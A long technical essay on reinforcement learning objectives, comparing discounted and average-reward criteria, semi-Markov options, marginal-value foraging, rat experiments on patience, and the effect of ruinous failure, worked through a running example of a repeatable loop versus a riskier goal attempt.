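In Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's test environment from *Models of Optimal Behavior*, the agent chooses once among three paths. Each path gives no reward for a while and then a steady reward forever.

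| Path | Steps without reward | Reward per step afterwards (gain) | Bias | Best total return for deadlines of | Best discounted return for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −4 | 3 to 5 steps | below 0.585 |
| B | 5 | 10 | −50 | 6 to 15 steps | 0.585 to 0.909 |
| C | 6 | 11 | −66 | 17 steps or more | above 0.909 |

The discounted return of a path with delay $d$ and later reward $g$ is $g\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$. Path B therefore overtakes A when $10\gamma^5 > 2\gamma^2$, which simplifies to $\gamma^3 > 1/5$. C overtakes B when $11\gamma > 10$, so the Blackwell discount factor is 10/11.

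Once the delay has passed, the total return over $h$ steps is $g(h-d)$, which is $h$ times the gain plus the bias. C's gain is 1 higher than B's and its bias is 16 lower, so the two tie at 16 steps. In the ending task, the loop and an immediate attempt tie at 100 steps for the same reason.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write that with $h = 1000$ the second action, path B, is optimal. This seems to be a slip, because over 1,000 steps B earns $10 \times 995 = 9{,}950$ points and C earns $11 \times 994 = 10{,}934$. Their broader claim is unaffected, since the best path is A with $h=5$ and B with $\gamma=0.9$, while C always has the highest average reward.

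### The dispute over discounting in continuing tasks

Naik and colleagues think the choice between the two criteria matters a great deal in tasks that never end, even if patient discounted agents end up maximising the average. They argue that in such tasks, discounting does not define what the agent should maximise once it uses *function approximation*, meaning it represents its policy by a formula with a limited number of parameters, such as a neural network, rather than by a table with an entry for every state.

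Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as that of every other policy from every state. With a tabular representation, some policy always meets this condition. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent such a policy, and the policies it can represent may each be better from some states and worse from others.

A small invented task shows the problem. The agent alternates between states A and B, but cannot tell them apart, so it must always take the same action. Action $x$ pays 3 points in A and nothing in B, while action $y$ pays 2 points in B and nothing in A. At $\gamma=0.5$, the discounted returns are:

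| Action | Starting from A | Starting from B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| $y$ | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Neither action is better from both states, so the usual definition does not rank them. The gain is a single number for each policy, and it is higher for $x$.

One reply is to weight the states by how likely the agent is to start in each. Dewanto and Gallagher write the discounted objective this way, which assigns one number to every policy. Naik and colleagues reject this option because it gives too much importance to the beginning of a task that never ends. In the invented task, an agent that starts in B would choose $y$, and so gain an early lead but lose half a point per step forever.

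The reply seems to show that discounting can define an optimisation problem, despite the title of Naik and colleagues' paper. They still object that it is the wrong problem. This objection is persuasive if $\gamma$ is only a convenience, but much less so if $\gamma$ represents a real interest rate, since early rewards are then worth more.

Alternatively, one can average the discounted returns from all states, weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there. This average equals the gain divided by $1-\gamma$, for any $\gamma$. In the invented task, $x$ averages $(4+2)/2 = 3$, which is its gain of 1.5 divided by $1-\gamma = 0.5$. The discount factor therefore does not affect the ranking, which is the same as under average reward.

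Ordinary discounted algorithms do not maximise the average reward at every $\gamma$. Q-learning picks the best action separately in each state, without accounting for how that choice changes the time spent in other states. With $\gamma=0.8$ in the restarting task, it would choose the loop and earn 1 point per step instead of 5.

A more practical answer is to raise $\gamma$ above the Blackwell discount factor. In the invented task, $x$ is better from both states once $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. Naik and colleagues accept that a high enough discount factor exists, but object that nobody knows it in advance and that learning becomes unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher found empirically that the threshold was about 0.83 for a small navigation task. Q-learning with $\gamma$ near that value reached the best gain faster than with higher values.

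Many people use discounting even though they don't want to maximise discounted reward. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) studies tasks of up to 2,000 steps in which the goal is to maximise undiscounted total reward. Training with a discount factor below 1 improved performance, even though at $\gamma=0.99$ a reward a thousand steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value.

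Common algorithms also do not follow the discounted objective exactly. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that should raise its return. For the discounted return, the update from step $t$ should carry a weight of $\gamma^t$. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) notes that practitioners usually omit this weight but still use discounted value estimates. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) cites a proof that the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective, and treats it as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. On this view, $\gamma$ is a setting of the algorithm, much as Naik and colleagues recommend.

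Discounting has two advantages. Lowering $\gamma$ makes estimates less noisy but introduces some bias towards early rewards. Discounted methods also work whatever the structure of the task, whereas most average-reward methods assume that the best gain is the same from every state. A learning agent usually cannot check this assumption, and the ending task violates it.

The gain can also jump when the policy barely changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention this as a difficulty for gradient methods. Suppose an agent in the ending task loops, but on each step has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an attempt by accident. It will eventually start one, so its gain is 0, while an agent that always loops has a gain of 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, these accidental attempts lower the discounted return from 100 by only about 0.002.

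Average-reward methods can do well when the assumptions hold. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained agents to meet requirements that apply over unlimited time, such as visiting a place again and again. In continuing tasks, their method outperformed the discounted methods they compared it with. They chose tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so the results are not evidence about tasks with irreversible choices.

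### Where the agreement breaks down

The proof that a Blackwell discount factor exists relies on there being finitely many policies. With infinitely many, the discount factors at which two policies have equal value can get arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose an agent can wait any number of steps $k$ and then earn $1 - 1/k$ points per step forever. The best wait is 10 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps at $\gamma=0.9999$ (each tied with waiting one more step). The best wait keeps growing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no single wait is best for all discount factors near 1.

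Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy exists (one that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1), it may not maximise the average reward. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with infinitely many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. Flynn also gives conditions that rule this out.

Hutter compares the two criteria without assuming an MDP, for any bounded stream of rewards and any discount weights that never increase with time. The average value is the limit of the mean reward over the first $m$ steps as $m$ grows. The discounted value is the limit, as $k$ grows, of the weighted sum of rewards from step $k$ onwards divided by the total weight of those steps. The discount weights stay fixed as $k$ grows, whereas in Blackwell's approach $\gamma$ approaches 1. Hutter proves that if both limits exist, they are equal.

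Often only one of the two limits exists. Repeated attempts in the restarting task average 5 points per step. But with $\gamma=0.95$, the normalised discounted value cycles forever between 2.9 at the start of each attempt and 7.8 just before the prize. Geometric discounting has a fixed horizon, so it never averages over enough attempts to converge.

With weights such as $1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and the discounted value settles at 5. More generally, Hutter shows that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value settles whenever the average does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average settles whenever the discounted value does.

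Average reward may not converge. In Hutter's example, the agent gets 1 point for one step, nothing for two, 1 point per step for four, nothing for eight, and so on. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, because each run is longer than all the earlier runs combined. A discount whose horizon grows faster than the agent's age smooths out these runs and gives 1/2.

The theorem compares two ways of valuing one reward stream, but they can still lead to different choices. In the restarting task, an agent with $\gamma=0.8$ chooses the loop, whose average and normalised discounted values are both 1, although repeated attempts would average 5.

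## Choices that take different amounts of time

In all the calculations so far, every decision took one step. The agent in the running example has nothing to decide for 19 of the 20 steps of a goal attempt, so the whole attempt can be treated as a single decision, which also leaves the agent fewer decisions to learn about. One decision may then take 20 steps and another 150, and an agent that averages its reward per decision can prefer an exploit that earns a fifth as much per step as the goal attempt.

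### Options and semi-Markov decision processes

A course of action that the agent chooses as a single decision is an *option*. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, define an option by the states where it can start, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state. The goal attempt becomes an option that starts at the start state and stops when the agent returns there. The loop can become one too, for example by going round 150 times before the agent chooses again. (The start state looks the same after every round, so the state needs a counter for this. Without a counter, the option could stop with probability 1/150 after each round, which gives the same average length.)

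A *semi-Markov decision process*, or SMDP, models choices that take different amounts of time. Each action leads to a reward and a new state after a duration that may be random. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward, the next state and the duration. An MDP is the special case in which every duration is 1.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proved in 1999 that any MDP with a fixed set of options forms an SMDP. The agent follows a fixed policy while an option runs, so the state where the option starts determines the probabilities of where it ends, how much it earns and how long it lasts. The SMDP needs only the states where options can start or stop. In the restarting task, that is only the start state, so the SMDP has one state with two choices instead of 20 states.

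This holds only if the options stay fixed. If learning changes an option's policy, the option's reward and duration change, and the agent faces a different SMDP. Fruit and Lazaric also require every option to end in finite time with probability 1. This excludes an option that loops forever, since an agent that chose it would never make another decision.

### Counting steps instead of decisions

In the restarting task, the two options compare as follows:

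| Option | Expected reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 rounds of the loop | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| Goal attempt | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The loop earns 50 more points than the attempt per decision, but the attempt earns five times as much per step. Whether comparing points per decision gives the wrong ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of how many rounds of the loop to group into one option. With 99 rounds the loop would rank below the attempt, and with 101 above it, although it earns 1 point per step at any length.

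The same trap exists in ordinary games. Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015), in *Optimal Nudging*, describe a hypothetical game that pays $1 for a win and costs $1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a hasty one takes 10 moves but wins only 60% of the time. The cautious strategy is better for a single game, earning $1 against an expected $0.20. But the hasty strategy earns more for somebody who plays all day, averaging 2 cents per move against 1 cent.

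The remedy is to charge each choice for the time it takes. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, give the optimality equation for SMDPs in which the best reward rate $g$ is the same from every state:

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) - g\,t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} q(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of the whole option, $t(s,a)$ is its expected duration, and $q(s,a)$ is the relative value of choosing it in state $s$. This equation subtracts $g$ for every unit of time, whereas the equation for an ordinary MDP subtracts it once per decision.

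Both options in the example lead back to the start, so only reward minus rate times duration matters. At a rate of 5, the loop scores $150-5\times150=-600$ and the attempt scores $100-5\times20=0$. A loop of $k$ rounds scores $-4k$, so it scores lower than the attempt for any number of rounds.

Fruit and Lazaric measure a learning agent's losses in the same way. They define *regret* as the best rate multiplied by the time elapsed, minus the reward the agent has collected. An agent that chooses the loop option ten times collects 1,500 points in 1,500 steps. At the best rate, it could have expected 7,500 points in that time, so its regret is 6,000 points.

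The test uses the best rate, which the agent doesn't know at first. Uribe Muriel and colleagues propose guessing it. With a guessed rate, each choice has a definite score, and the agent faces an ordinary total-reward problem that any standard method can solve. The solution then helps improve the guess. In the running example, a guess of 3 gives the attempt a score of 40, so the agent can earn more than 3 per step and the guess was too low. A guess of 6 gives both options negative scores, so it was too high.

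For guesses below about 0.38, the loop scores higher than the attempt. Counting reward per decision is equivalent to guessing zero, which ignores how long each choice takes.

A discounted agent needs a similar correction. If it discounts once per decision and counts each option's reward in full at that decision, looping is worth $150/(1-\gamma)$ and attempting is worth $100/(1-\gamma)$, so looping wins at every $\gamma$. If it discounts by elapsed time, it weights each reward within an option according to the step on which the reward arrives, and multiplies the value of whatever follows an option of duration $\tau$ by $\gamma^\tau$. At $\gamma=0.99$, looping is then worth 100 and attempting is worth 453.7, the same values as when the agent made a decision on every step.

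### Durations that vary

So far, a failed attempt has taken as long as a successful one. Suppose instead that the agent notices failure after 5 steps and returns to the start immediately. Half the attempts then take 20 steps and earn 200 points, and half take 5 steps and earn nothing.

In 1,000 attempts, the agent expects 500 successes and 500 failures. It collects 100,000 points in $500\times20+500\times5=12{,}500$ steps, so its rate is 8 points per step. The general rule is to divide the expected reward by the expected duration, here

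$$\frac{100}{12.5}=8$$

Averaging the rates of individual attempts gives the correct overall rate only if each rate is weighted by the time the attempt takes. A success earns 10 points per step and a failure earns 0, but a success takes four times as long, so the weighted average is again $0.8\times10+0.2\times0=8$. An unweighted average gives 5 because it counts each attempt equally.

The wrong average of 5 is also the rate the agent earned before it could notice failure early. The two match because a failed attempt has a rate of 0 however long it lasts, so averaging the rates ignores the time the agent saves by stopping early. If the loop gave 6 points per step, an agent that averaged the rates would choose it and earn 2 points per step less than it would by pursuing the goal.

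Dividing one expectation by the other can also turn an SMDP back into an MDP. Fruit and Lazaric use a standard conversion that replaces each option's reward with its expected reward divided by its expected duration. It also lowers the probability of moving to another state in proportion to the duration, so a long option keeps the agent in the same state for longer. The best reward rate and the best policy stay the same.

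Under discounting, the expected duration isn't enough to value an attempt, because later rewards are weighted on average by $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$, which differs from $\gamma$ raised to the average duration. With early notice of failure, repeated attempts are worth about 715 points at $\gamma=0.99$, up from 453.7. Impatient agents gain much less, and the lowest discount factor at which the attempt beats the 1-point loop falls only from 0.871 to 0.856.

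### A proposal to use the harmonic mean

Shtossel and colleagues argue that dividing average reward by average duration can be incorrect when rewards and durations change over time. They propose taking the harmonic mean of the rates of individual choices instead. For example, a driver who covers the same distance twice, once at 20 km/h and once at 40 km/h, has an average speed equal to the harmonic mean, about 26.7 km/h. This is lower than the ordinary mean of 30 km/h because the slower trip takes longer.

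The harmonic mean is undefined when any rate is zero, and it gives unreliable results when some rates are negative. Shtossel and colleagues therefore take separate harmonic means of the positive and negative rates, then average these with any zeros, weighting each group by its number of observations.

For the attempt with early notice of failure, the two rates are 10 and 0, so their mean is $(10+0)/2=5$, the same wrong answer as before. The driver's example works because both trips cover the same distance, whereas a success and a failure yield very different rewards.

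The problem gets worse if a failed attempt earns 1 point. The true rate rises slightly, to $201/25=8.04$. But the failure now has a positive rate of 0.2, and the harmonic mean of 10 and 0.2 is 0.39. An agent using this estimate would conclude that attempting the goal earns less than looping. The drop from 5 to 0.39 also contradicts a theorem in the same paper, which says the new mean never falls when one of the rates rises. The proof sketch omits the case where a rate rises from zero.

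Shtossel and colleagues define the reward rate as total reward over total time, which gives 8 in the original example, and they accept that the ordinary estimate is generally correct when rewards and durations are stationary. They argue for the new mean in cases where rewards drift. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between an action whose reward grew steadily and another whose reward and duration both swung up and down while growing ever faster. They varied the difficulty by changing how soon the second action became the better one, and tried 400 combinations of learning rates. The harmonic method learned to choose the second action more often than two existing methods at every level of difficulty, and it still succeeded on problems where the success rate of the existing methods had fallen to 0%.

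This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents experienced 1,000 steps and in the harder versions the second action became better only after that, in one case after about 4,500 steps. The agents therefore had no evidence for the choice that counted as correct, and the harmonic method may simply have had a bias that suited the test.

The other test used minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2012 to September 2025, divided into 21 segments. Agents chose each minute whether to buy or sell, and each trade took between 5 and 45 seconds. The harmonic method did no better than the others when the durations were random, but it beat them in most cases when larger rewards took longer. However, the next decision came a minute later however long the trade took, so a slow trade apparently didn't make the agent miss any later opportunities. In the running example, those missed opportunities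 are the reason for dividing by time.

Drift is a good reason to give recent experience more weight. The existing method Relaxed-SMART does this by dividing a moving average of rewards by a moving average of durations. On the running example, this ratio would settle near 8.

### Learning the rate from experience

The simplest learning method is SMART, which Tapas Das and colleagues published in 1999. It keeps a running total of reward and another of time, divides the first by the second to estimate the rate, and subtracts that rate times the duration from the reward of each choice. Relative-value-iteration Q-learning, which Yu and colleagues study, instead gets its estimate of the rate from the values it has learned. It stores two numbers for each option in each state, a value $Q$ and an average duration $T$, and updates them as follows:

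1. The agent takes option $a$ in state $s$, and observes the reward $R$, the duration $\tau$ and the new state $s'$.
2. It adds the highest value available in $s'$ to $R$ and subtracts the old value $Q(s,a)$.
3. It divides the result by $T(s,a)$, its current estimate of the option's average duration.
4. It subtracts $f(Q)$, its current estimate of the best rate, and changes $Q(s,a)$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of what is left.
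5. It moves $T(s,a)$ part of the way towards $\tau$.

In one formula, steps 2 to 4 are

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{R + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)}{T(s,a)} - f(Q)\right)$$

The full method also stops $T$ from getting too close to zero early on. A simple choice for $f(Q)$ is the largest stored value. A value can serve as a rate because only differences between values matter, so the method can shift them all until $f(Q)$ equals the best rate. If all the values are too high, $f(Q)$ is too high, and each update pulls the values down.

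In the example with early notice of failure, suppose the agent already knows the average durations, which are 12.5 steps for the attempt and 150 for the loop option. Both values start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Experience | Result of steps 2 to 4, before multiplying by α | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 200/12.5 − 0 = 16 | attempt: 1.6 |
| Attempt fails | 0/12.5 − 1.6 = −1.6 | attempt: 1.44 |
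| Loop option, 150 rounds | 151.44/150 − 1.44 = −0.43 | loop: −0.043 |

After three choices, the agent already ranks the loop below the attempt. In the long run, the attempt's value settles at 8 and the loop's at −1,042. The gap is 1,050 because the loop earns that much less than a rate of 8 would earn in the same time ($150-8\times150=-1{,}050$).

In step 3, it matters that the agent divides each reward by the average duration. A success then counts as $200/12.5=16$ and a failure as 0, which average to the correct 8. If the agent divided each reward by the duration of that attempt instead, it would get 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, and settle on 5.

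### What the convergence proofs cover

Yu and colleagues prove that this method works for any *weakly communicating* SMDP with finitely many states and actions. In such an SMDP, there is one group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and it eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever it does. The restarting task is weakly communicating, but the ending task isn't, because the agent can stay at the start forever and can never return there after an attempt. Yu and Heidt have since built on these results to handle more general tasks.

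The proof also requires that durations and rewards have finite variance and that durations can't all be vanishingly short. The step size $\alpha$ must shrink over time, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite, and the agent must keep trying every option in every state in a balanced way. Many functions $f$ work, as long as $f$ changes smoothly enough and rises whenever all the values rise together. For example, a designer who knows that the best rate lies in some range can make $f$ react more strongly whenever the estimate leaves that range.

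Under these conditions, the estimated rate converges to the best rate with probability 1, and from some point on the agent's highest-valued options form an optimal policy. Earlier proofs of such results had gaps. One relied on an unproved assertion, and later ones, including work by two of the same authors, contained an incorrect argument.

Convergence is harder to establish for the individual values. A weakly communicating task can have infinitely many solutions that differ by more than a constant, and the values might keep drifting among them, ever more slowly, without converging. Yu and colleagues show that the values do converge to a single solution, which depends on chance, if the step size shrinks suitably. A step size of $1/(An)$ at the $n$th update works if $A$ is large enough and the updates and duration estimates meet certain conditions. In the running example, $A$ must exceed about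 2.3.

A method that converges in the long run may still have inaccurate values after a million updates. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove the first bound on the error after a finite number of iterations for options. After $k$ iterations, the expected squared error in the values is at most proportional to $1/k$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many iterations. This error measure excludes any constant added to all the values.

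An agent can update its estimate of an option's value only when the option finishes, or after every step inside the option. The first method has a larger error bound because the agent also has to estimate how long options last.

Both versions look several decisions or steps ahead before each update. In a small navigation task with four rooms, agents converged faster when they looked six decisions ahead (or five steps, for an agent that learned inside options) than when they looked one ahead. Saha and colleagues also found a mistake in earlier analyses of methods without options, which chose the intermediate actions using the current values rather than values that account for the steps remaining. In their counterexample, the correct estimate is 10, but the earlier method returns 0.

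The assumptions are stronger than those of Yu and colleagues. Each iteration updates every option in every state, which requires a simulator that can start in any state. An agent learning from a single stream of experience can't make these updates. The task must also be *unichain*, meaning that under every fixed policy the agent ends up in the same set of states wherever it starts.

Tasks with exploits can violate the unichain condition. Suppose a boat could circle forever in either of two lagoons. If its policy is to circle in whichever lagoon it is in, it stays in the lagoon where it started, so the task isn't unichain. The task is still weakly communicating if the boat can sail between the lagoons. Checking the condition can also be hard. Uribe Muriel and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on all large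 tasks. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their bound holds without the unichain condition and whether it extends to neural networks.

### A loop that pays less each time

The loop has given the same reward on every round so far, which makes the choice all or nothing. But many sources of reward run down with use. Biologists have studied this case since at least 1976, when Eric Charnov published the *marginal value theorem* about animals that feed in patches, such as a bird moving between bushes. Food gets harder to find the longer the bird stays in one bush, but flying to the next takes time. To maximise its overall feeding rate, the bird should leave when its rate in the current bush drops to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time.

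We can apply the same rule to an exploit. Suppose the loop gives 10 points on the first round, 9 on the second, and so on, and a goal attempt resets the loop's reward to 10. The attempt takes 20 steps and gives 100 points on average, as in the original restarting task.

| Rounds of the loop before each attempt | Points per cycle | Steps per cycle | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5.00 |
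| 3 | 127 | 23 | 5.52 |
| 5 | 140 | 25 | 5.60 |
| 6 | 145 | 26 | 5.58 |
| 10 | 155 | 30 | 5.17 |

The best plan is to loop five times and then attempt the goal. The fifth round yields 6 points, above the average of 5.6, and the sixth would yield only 5. If the attempt took 40 steps, the overall rate would be lower and the agent should loop seven times. A designer can therefore reduce the exploit by making the goal quicker to reach, but a loop that starts well above the average rate will always be worth a few rounds.

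An agent that discounts future reward stays longer. With $\gamma=0.9$, it gets the highest discounted return by staying for nine rounds, because the next round gives points immediately while the prize is at least 20 steps away. Staying this long lowers its reward rate to 5.31 points per step.

### Why a rate maximiser can look impatient

In experiments on impatience, people and animals choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Their choices usually fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls fastest over short delays. Many economists regard this as irrational, because only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent over time.

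Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, show that an agent with no discounting at all can produce the same curve. They ask what immediate reward, taking no time, would leave the agent with the same overall rate as a delayed one. The answer is the reward minus the rate times the delay, the same quantity that ranked the loop and the attempt above. But the overall rate itself depends on the delay. If the agent spends time $t_o$ on everything else in each cycle, and earns at rate $\rho_o$ while it does so, a reward $r$ that takes time $t$ is worth

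$$r - g\,t = \frac{r-\rho_o\,t}{1+t/t_o}$$

where $g$ is the agent's overall rate if it accepts the reward.

Suppose an agent spends 20 steps between opportunities and earns nothing in that time. A reward of 100 points is worth 50 if it takes 20 steps and 25 if it takes 60. An exponential curve fitted to the first value would give 12.5 for the second. So the agent appears to discount hyperbolically, and more steeply when there is less time between opportunities. With 200 steps between opportunities, the same rewards would be worth about 91 and 77, and an observer would judge the agent to be much more patient.

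A hyperbola can describe a rate maximiser's choices, but the maximiser doesn't weight rewards by delay. The simulated agent of Lamont and colleagues actually discounted rewards hyperbolically, which made it keep postponing its large reward.

Rate maximisation doesn't explain all the data. Animals are close to optimal when they decide whether to accept or skip a single opportunity, but when they choose between two, they take the smaller, sooner reward too often. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that animals underweight the time they spend outside the activity they are considering, which means using too small a value of $t_o$ in the formula. As long as the outside rate $\rho_o$ is right, this mistake can't change the sign of an opportunity's value, so it doesn't affect whether to accept a single opportunity.

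Underestimating the time between choices can reverse a choice between two rewards. Suppose one reward is 10 points after 5 steps and the other is 20 points after 20 steps, with 40 unrewarded steps between choices. The larger reward gives the higher rate, 0.33 points per step against 0.22. An animal that perceived the 40 steps as 4 would calculate 0.83 for the larger reward and 1.11 for the smaller, and wrongly choose the smaller.

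Some of the same researchers reached nearly the same formula in an earlier theory. In *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014) assume that animals maximise their reward rate over a limited stretch of the past plus the delay to the next reward. The length of that stretch takes the place of $t_o$, so an animal with a short memory for rewards looks impatient. They argue that no animal could maximise its rate over an unlimited future, because it can't know what will be on offer and can't go without food for long. For example, 11,000 units of food after 100 days gives a higher rate than 10 units after a tenth of a day, but an animal that waited 100 days would starve.

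### Rats that stay too long

If animals maximise their reward rate, they should follow Charnov's rule. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues tested this with eight rats in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019). A rat pressed a lever for sugar water and received a little less each time. It could leave at any point by poking its nose into a hole. After a delay representing travel time, a fresh lever became available on the other side of the chamber. Another eight rats took part in a fifth experiment.

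| Change | What a rate maximiser would do | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| Travel takes 30 seconds instead of 10 | stay longer | stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| Reward shrinks by 16 μL per harvest instead of 8 | leave earlier | left 2.6 harvests earlier |
| All rewards and delays double | no change | stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| 3 seconds of the delay come before the reward instead of after | no change | left 2.3 harvests earlier |
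| Delay after the reward is 12 seconds instead of 3 | leave earlier | left 1.4 harvests earlier |

Whenever a change affected the best time to leave, the rats shifted their leaving time in the right direction. But they consistently stayed too long, by about 2 to 4.4 harvests on average in the first three experiments. They also responded to two changes that made no difference to the reward rate.

Kane and colleagues compared four explanations. A rat might dislike the act of leaving. It might value a double portion less than twice as much as a single one. It might misjudge delays, for instance by underestimating those that come after a reward. Or it might discount future rewards.

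The first two explanations can explain why rats stay too long, but not the result of the fourth experiment, because neither depends on whether a delay comes before or after the reward. Misjudged delays could explain that result. But if rats underestimated the delay after a reward, lengthening it should have made them overstay more, and Kane and colleagues found no significant difference.

They then fitted models of each explanation to the data. The models treated the task as a semi-Markov process, and the discounting versions discounted by elapsed time and counted all future rewards. *Quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which mixes a fast exponential with a slow one, fitted best across the foraging experiments. This is some evidence against the suggestion of Sutlief and colleagues, which resembles the misjudged-delay explanation if the time after a reward counts as outside time. However, Kane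 and colleagues did not test that exact suggestion.

The second group of rats also chose between 40 μL of sugar water after 1 second and up to 120 μL after as long as 6 seconds. In one version, a longer wait before the reward meant a shorter one afterwards, so waiting did not lower their reward rate. The rats still avoided long waits, but less strongly than when waiting lowered the rate. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting again fitted their choices best.

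If the same discounting causes both kinds of behaviour, a curve fitted to a rat's foraging should predict its choices between rewards. For three of the eight rats, it predicted those choices better than a curve fitted to other choices between rewards did. But for all eight rats, a curve fitted to choices between rewards predicted foraging less well than a curve fitted to foraging did. Kane and colleagues also cite a study of people in which maximising the long-run rate explained both kinds of decision better than ordinary hyperbolic discounting did.

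## The risk of failure and the value of finding out

Half of all goal attempts in the running example fail, but so far the main consequence of failing has been that the agent misses the prize. "Risk" can also mean that a failure ends the task for good (ruin), or that the agent doesn't know its chances (ignorance). Variance, ruin and ignorance affect the choice between the loop and the goal differently.

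### Variance

All three criteria use expected reward, so an agent that prefers the goal attempt to the loop does so because it expects more from the attempt, not because it likes risk. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, make the same point about an experiment in which wolves could take a pellet of dry food or gamble between their preferred food and a stone. The wolves gambled, but this doesn't show that they were risk-prone, because the preferred food may have been worth the chance of getting a stone. A proper test of risk preference offers a choice between a fixed and a variable amount of the same food, with the same mean.

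A risk-sensitive agent first converts an amount $X$ into a value $V(X)$ and then takes the average. Its *certainty equivalent* for a gamble is the sure amount that it likes equally well:

$$\text{CE} = V^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V(X)]\bigr)$$

If each extra point adds less value than the one before, the certainty equivalent is below the mean and the agent is risk-averse; if each adds more, the agent is risk-prone. For example, suppose $V(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and the agent has a single attempt at a goal worth 200 points, with a 0.5 probability of success, after which everything stops. The certainty equivalent is $(0.5\sqrt{200})^2 = 50$ points, which is half the mean but still more than the 20 points from looping. If the prize is instead 1,000 points with probability 0.1, the mean is still 100, but the certainty equivalent falls to 10, so the agent chooses the loop.

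Repetition weakens this effect. Suppose the task restarts so that the agent can make 100 of these long-shot attempts, and the agent values the outcome at the square root of its total points. Good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the certainty equivalent is about 9,800 points, against 2,000 from looping for the same time. The agent would therefore accept the 100 attempts, even though it would turn down a single one.

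Discounting favours a variable delay before a reward over a fixed delay with the same mean. At $\gamma=0.95$, 100 points after 20 steps are worth 35.8. If the delay is 10 or 30 steps with equal chance, they are worth 40.7 on average, because the early arrival gains more than the late one loses. Average reward depends only on the expected duration, so it ranks the two equally. Houston and Rosenström cite a 1996 review in which animals almost always preferred variable delays, but were mostly risk-averse or neutral about variable amounts. The preference for variable delays fits discounting better than rate maximisation, although the way animals perceive time might also explain it.

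### When failure is final

Suppose that a successful attempt returns the agent to the start, but a failed one ends the task with no further reward. Let $W$ be the discounted return from attempting the goal at every opportunity. Each attempt gives an expected prize of 100 points on step 20, and half the time the agent then gets to try again, so

$$W = 100\gamma^{19} + 0.5\gamma^{20}W, \qquad W = \frac{100\gamma^{19}}{1-0.5\gamma^{20}}$$

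| γ | Loop forever | Attempts until one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 46.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 139.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 192.4 |

The attempts have the higher return for $\gamma$ between about 0.873 and 0.994. The upper limit is higher than in the ending task, where it was 0.987, because success now allows another attempt.

Under average reward, the loop is better than the risky goal because a failed attempt ends all later rewards. An agent that keeps attempting the goal makes two attempts on average, including the one that fails, and collects an expected 200 points in total, which averages to zero per step over unlimited time. Variance doesn't affect this result, since the agent is still maximising an expected value.

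The result is the same for any fixed probability of failure above zero. Suppose only one attempt in a million fails. While the agent survives, it earns almost 10 points per step, ten times as much as the loop. But it is certain to fail eventually, so its gain is 0. If attempts never failed, the gain would be 10.

Over a long but finite period, the attempts earn much more than the loop. In a million steps the agent can make 50,000 attempts, with a 95% chance of surviving them all. Its expected total is about 9.75 million points, compared with 1 million from the loop. The loop catches up after about 200 million steps. An agent that discounts future reward prefers the attempts if its effective horizon is no more than about 180 million steps.

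The criteria disagree because the chance of surviving depends on both the risk and the time. If each attempt fails with probability $q$, the agent survives $N$ steps of attempts with probability $(1-q)^{N/20}$. This is close to 1 for any fixed $N$ if $q$ is small enough, but it falls to 0 as $N$ grows if $q$ is fixed above zero. Average reward and the limit $\gamma \to 1$ both hold $q$ fixed while the time horizon grows without bound, so eventual failure always determines how they rank the policies.

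A deadline again leads to a mixed plan. In the version where half the attempts fail, an agent that knows how much time is left should loop until 60 steps remain and then make up to three attempts. With $H \ge 60$ steps left, this plan earns an expected $H+115$ points. As in the ending task, a longer deadline only adds more looping.

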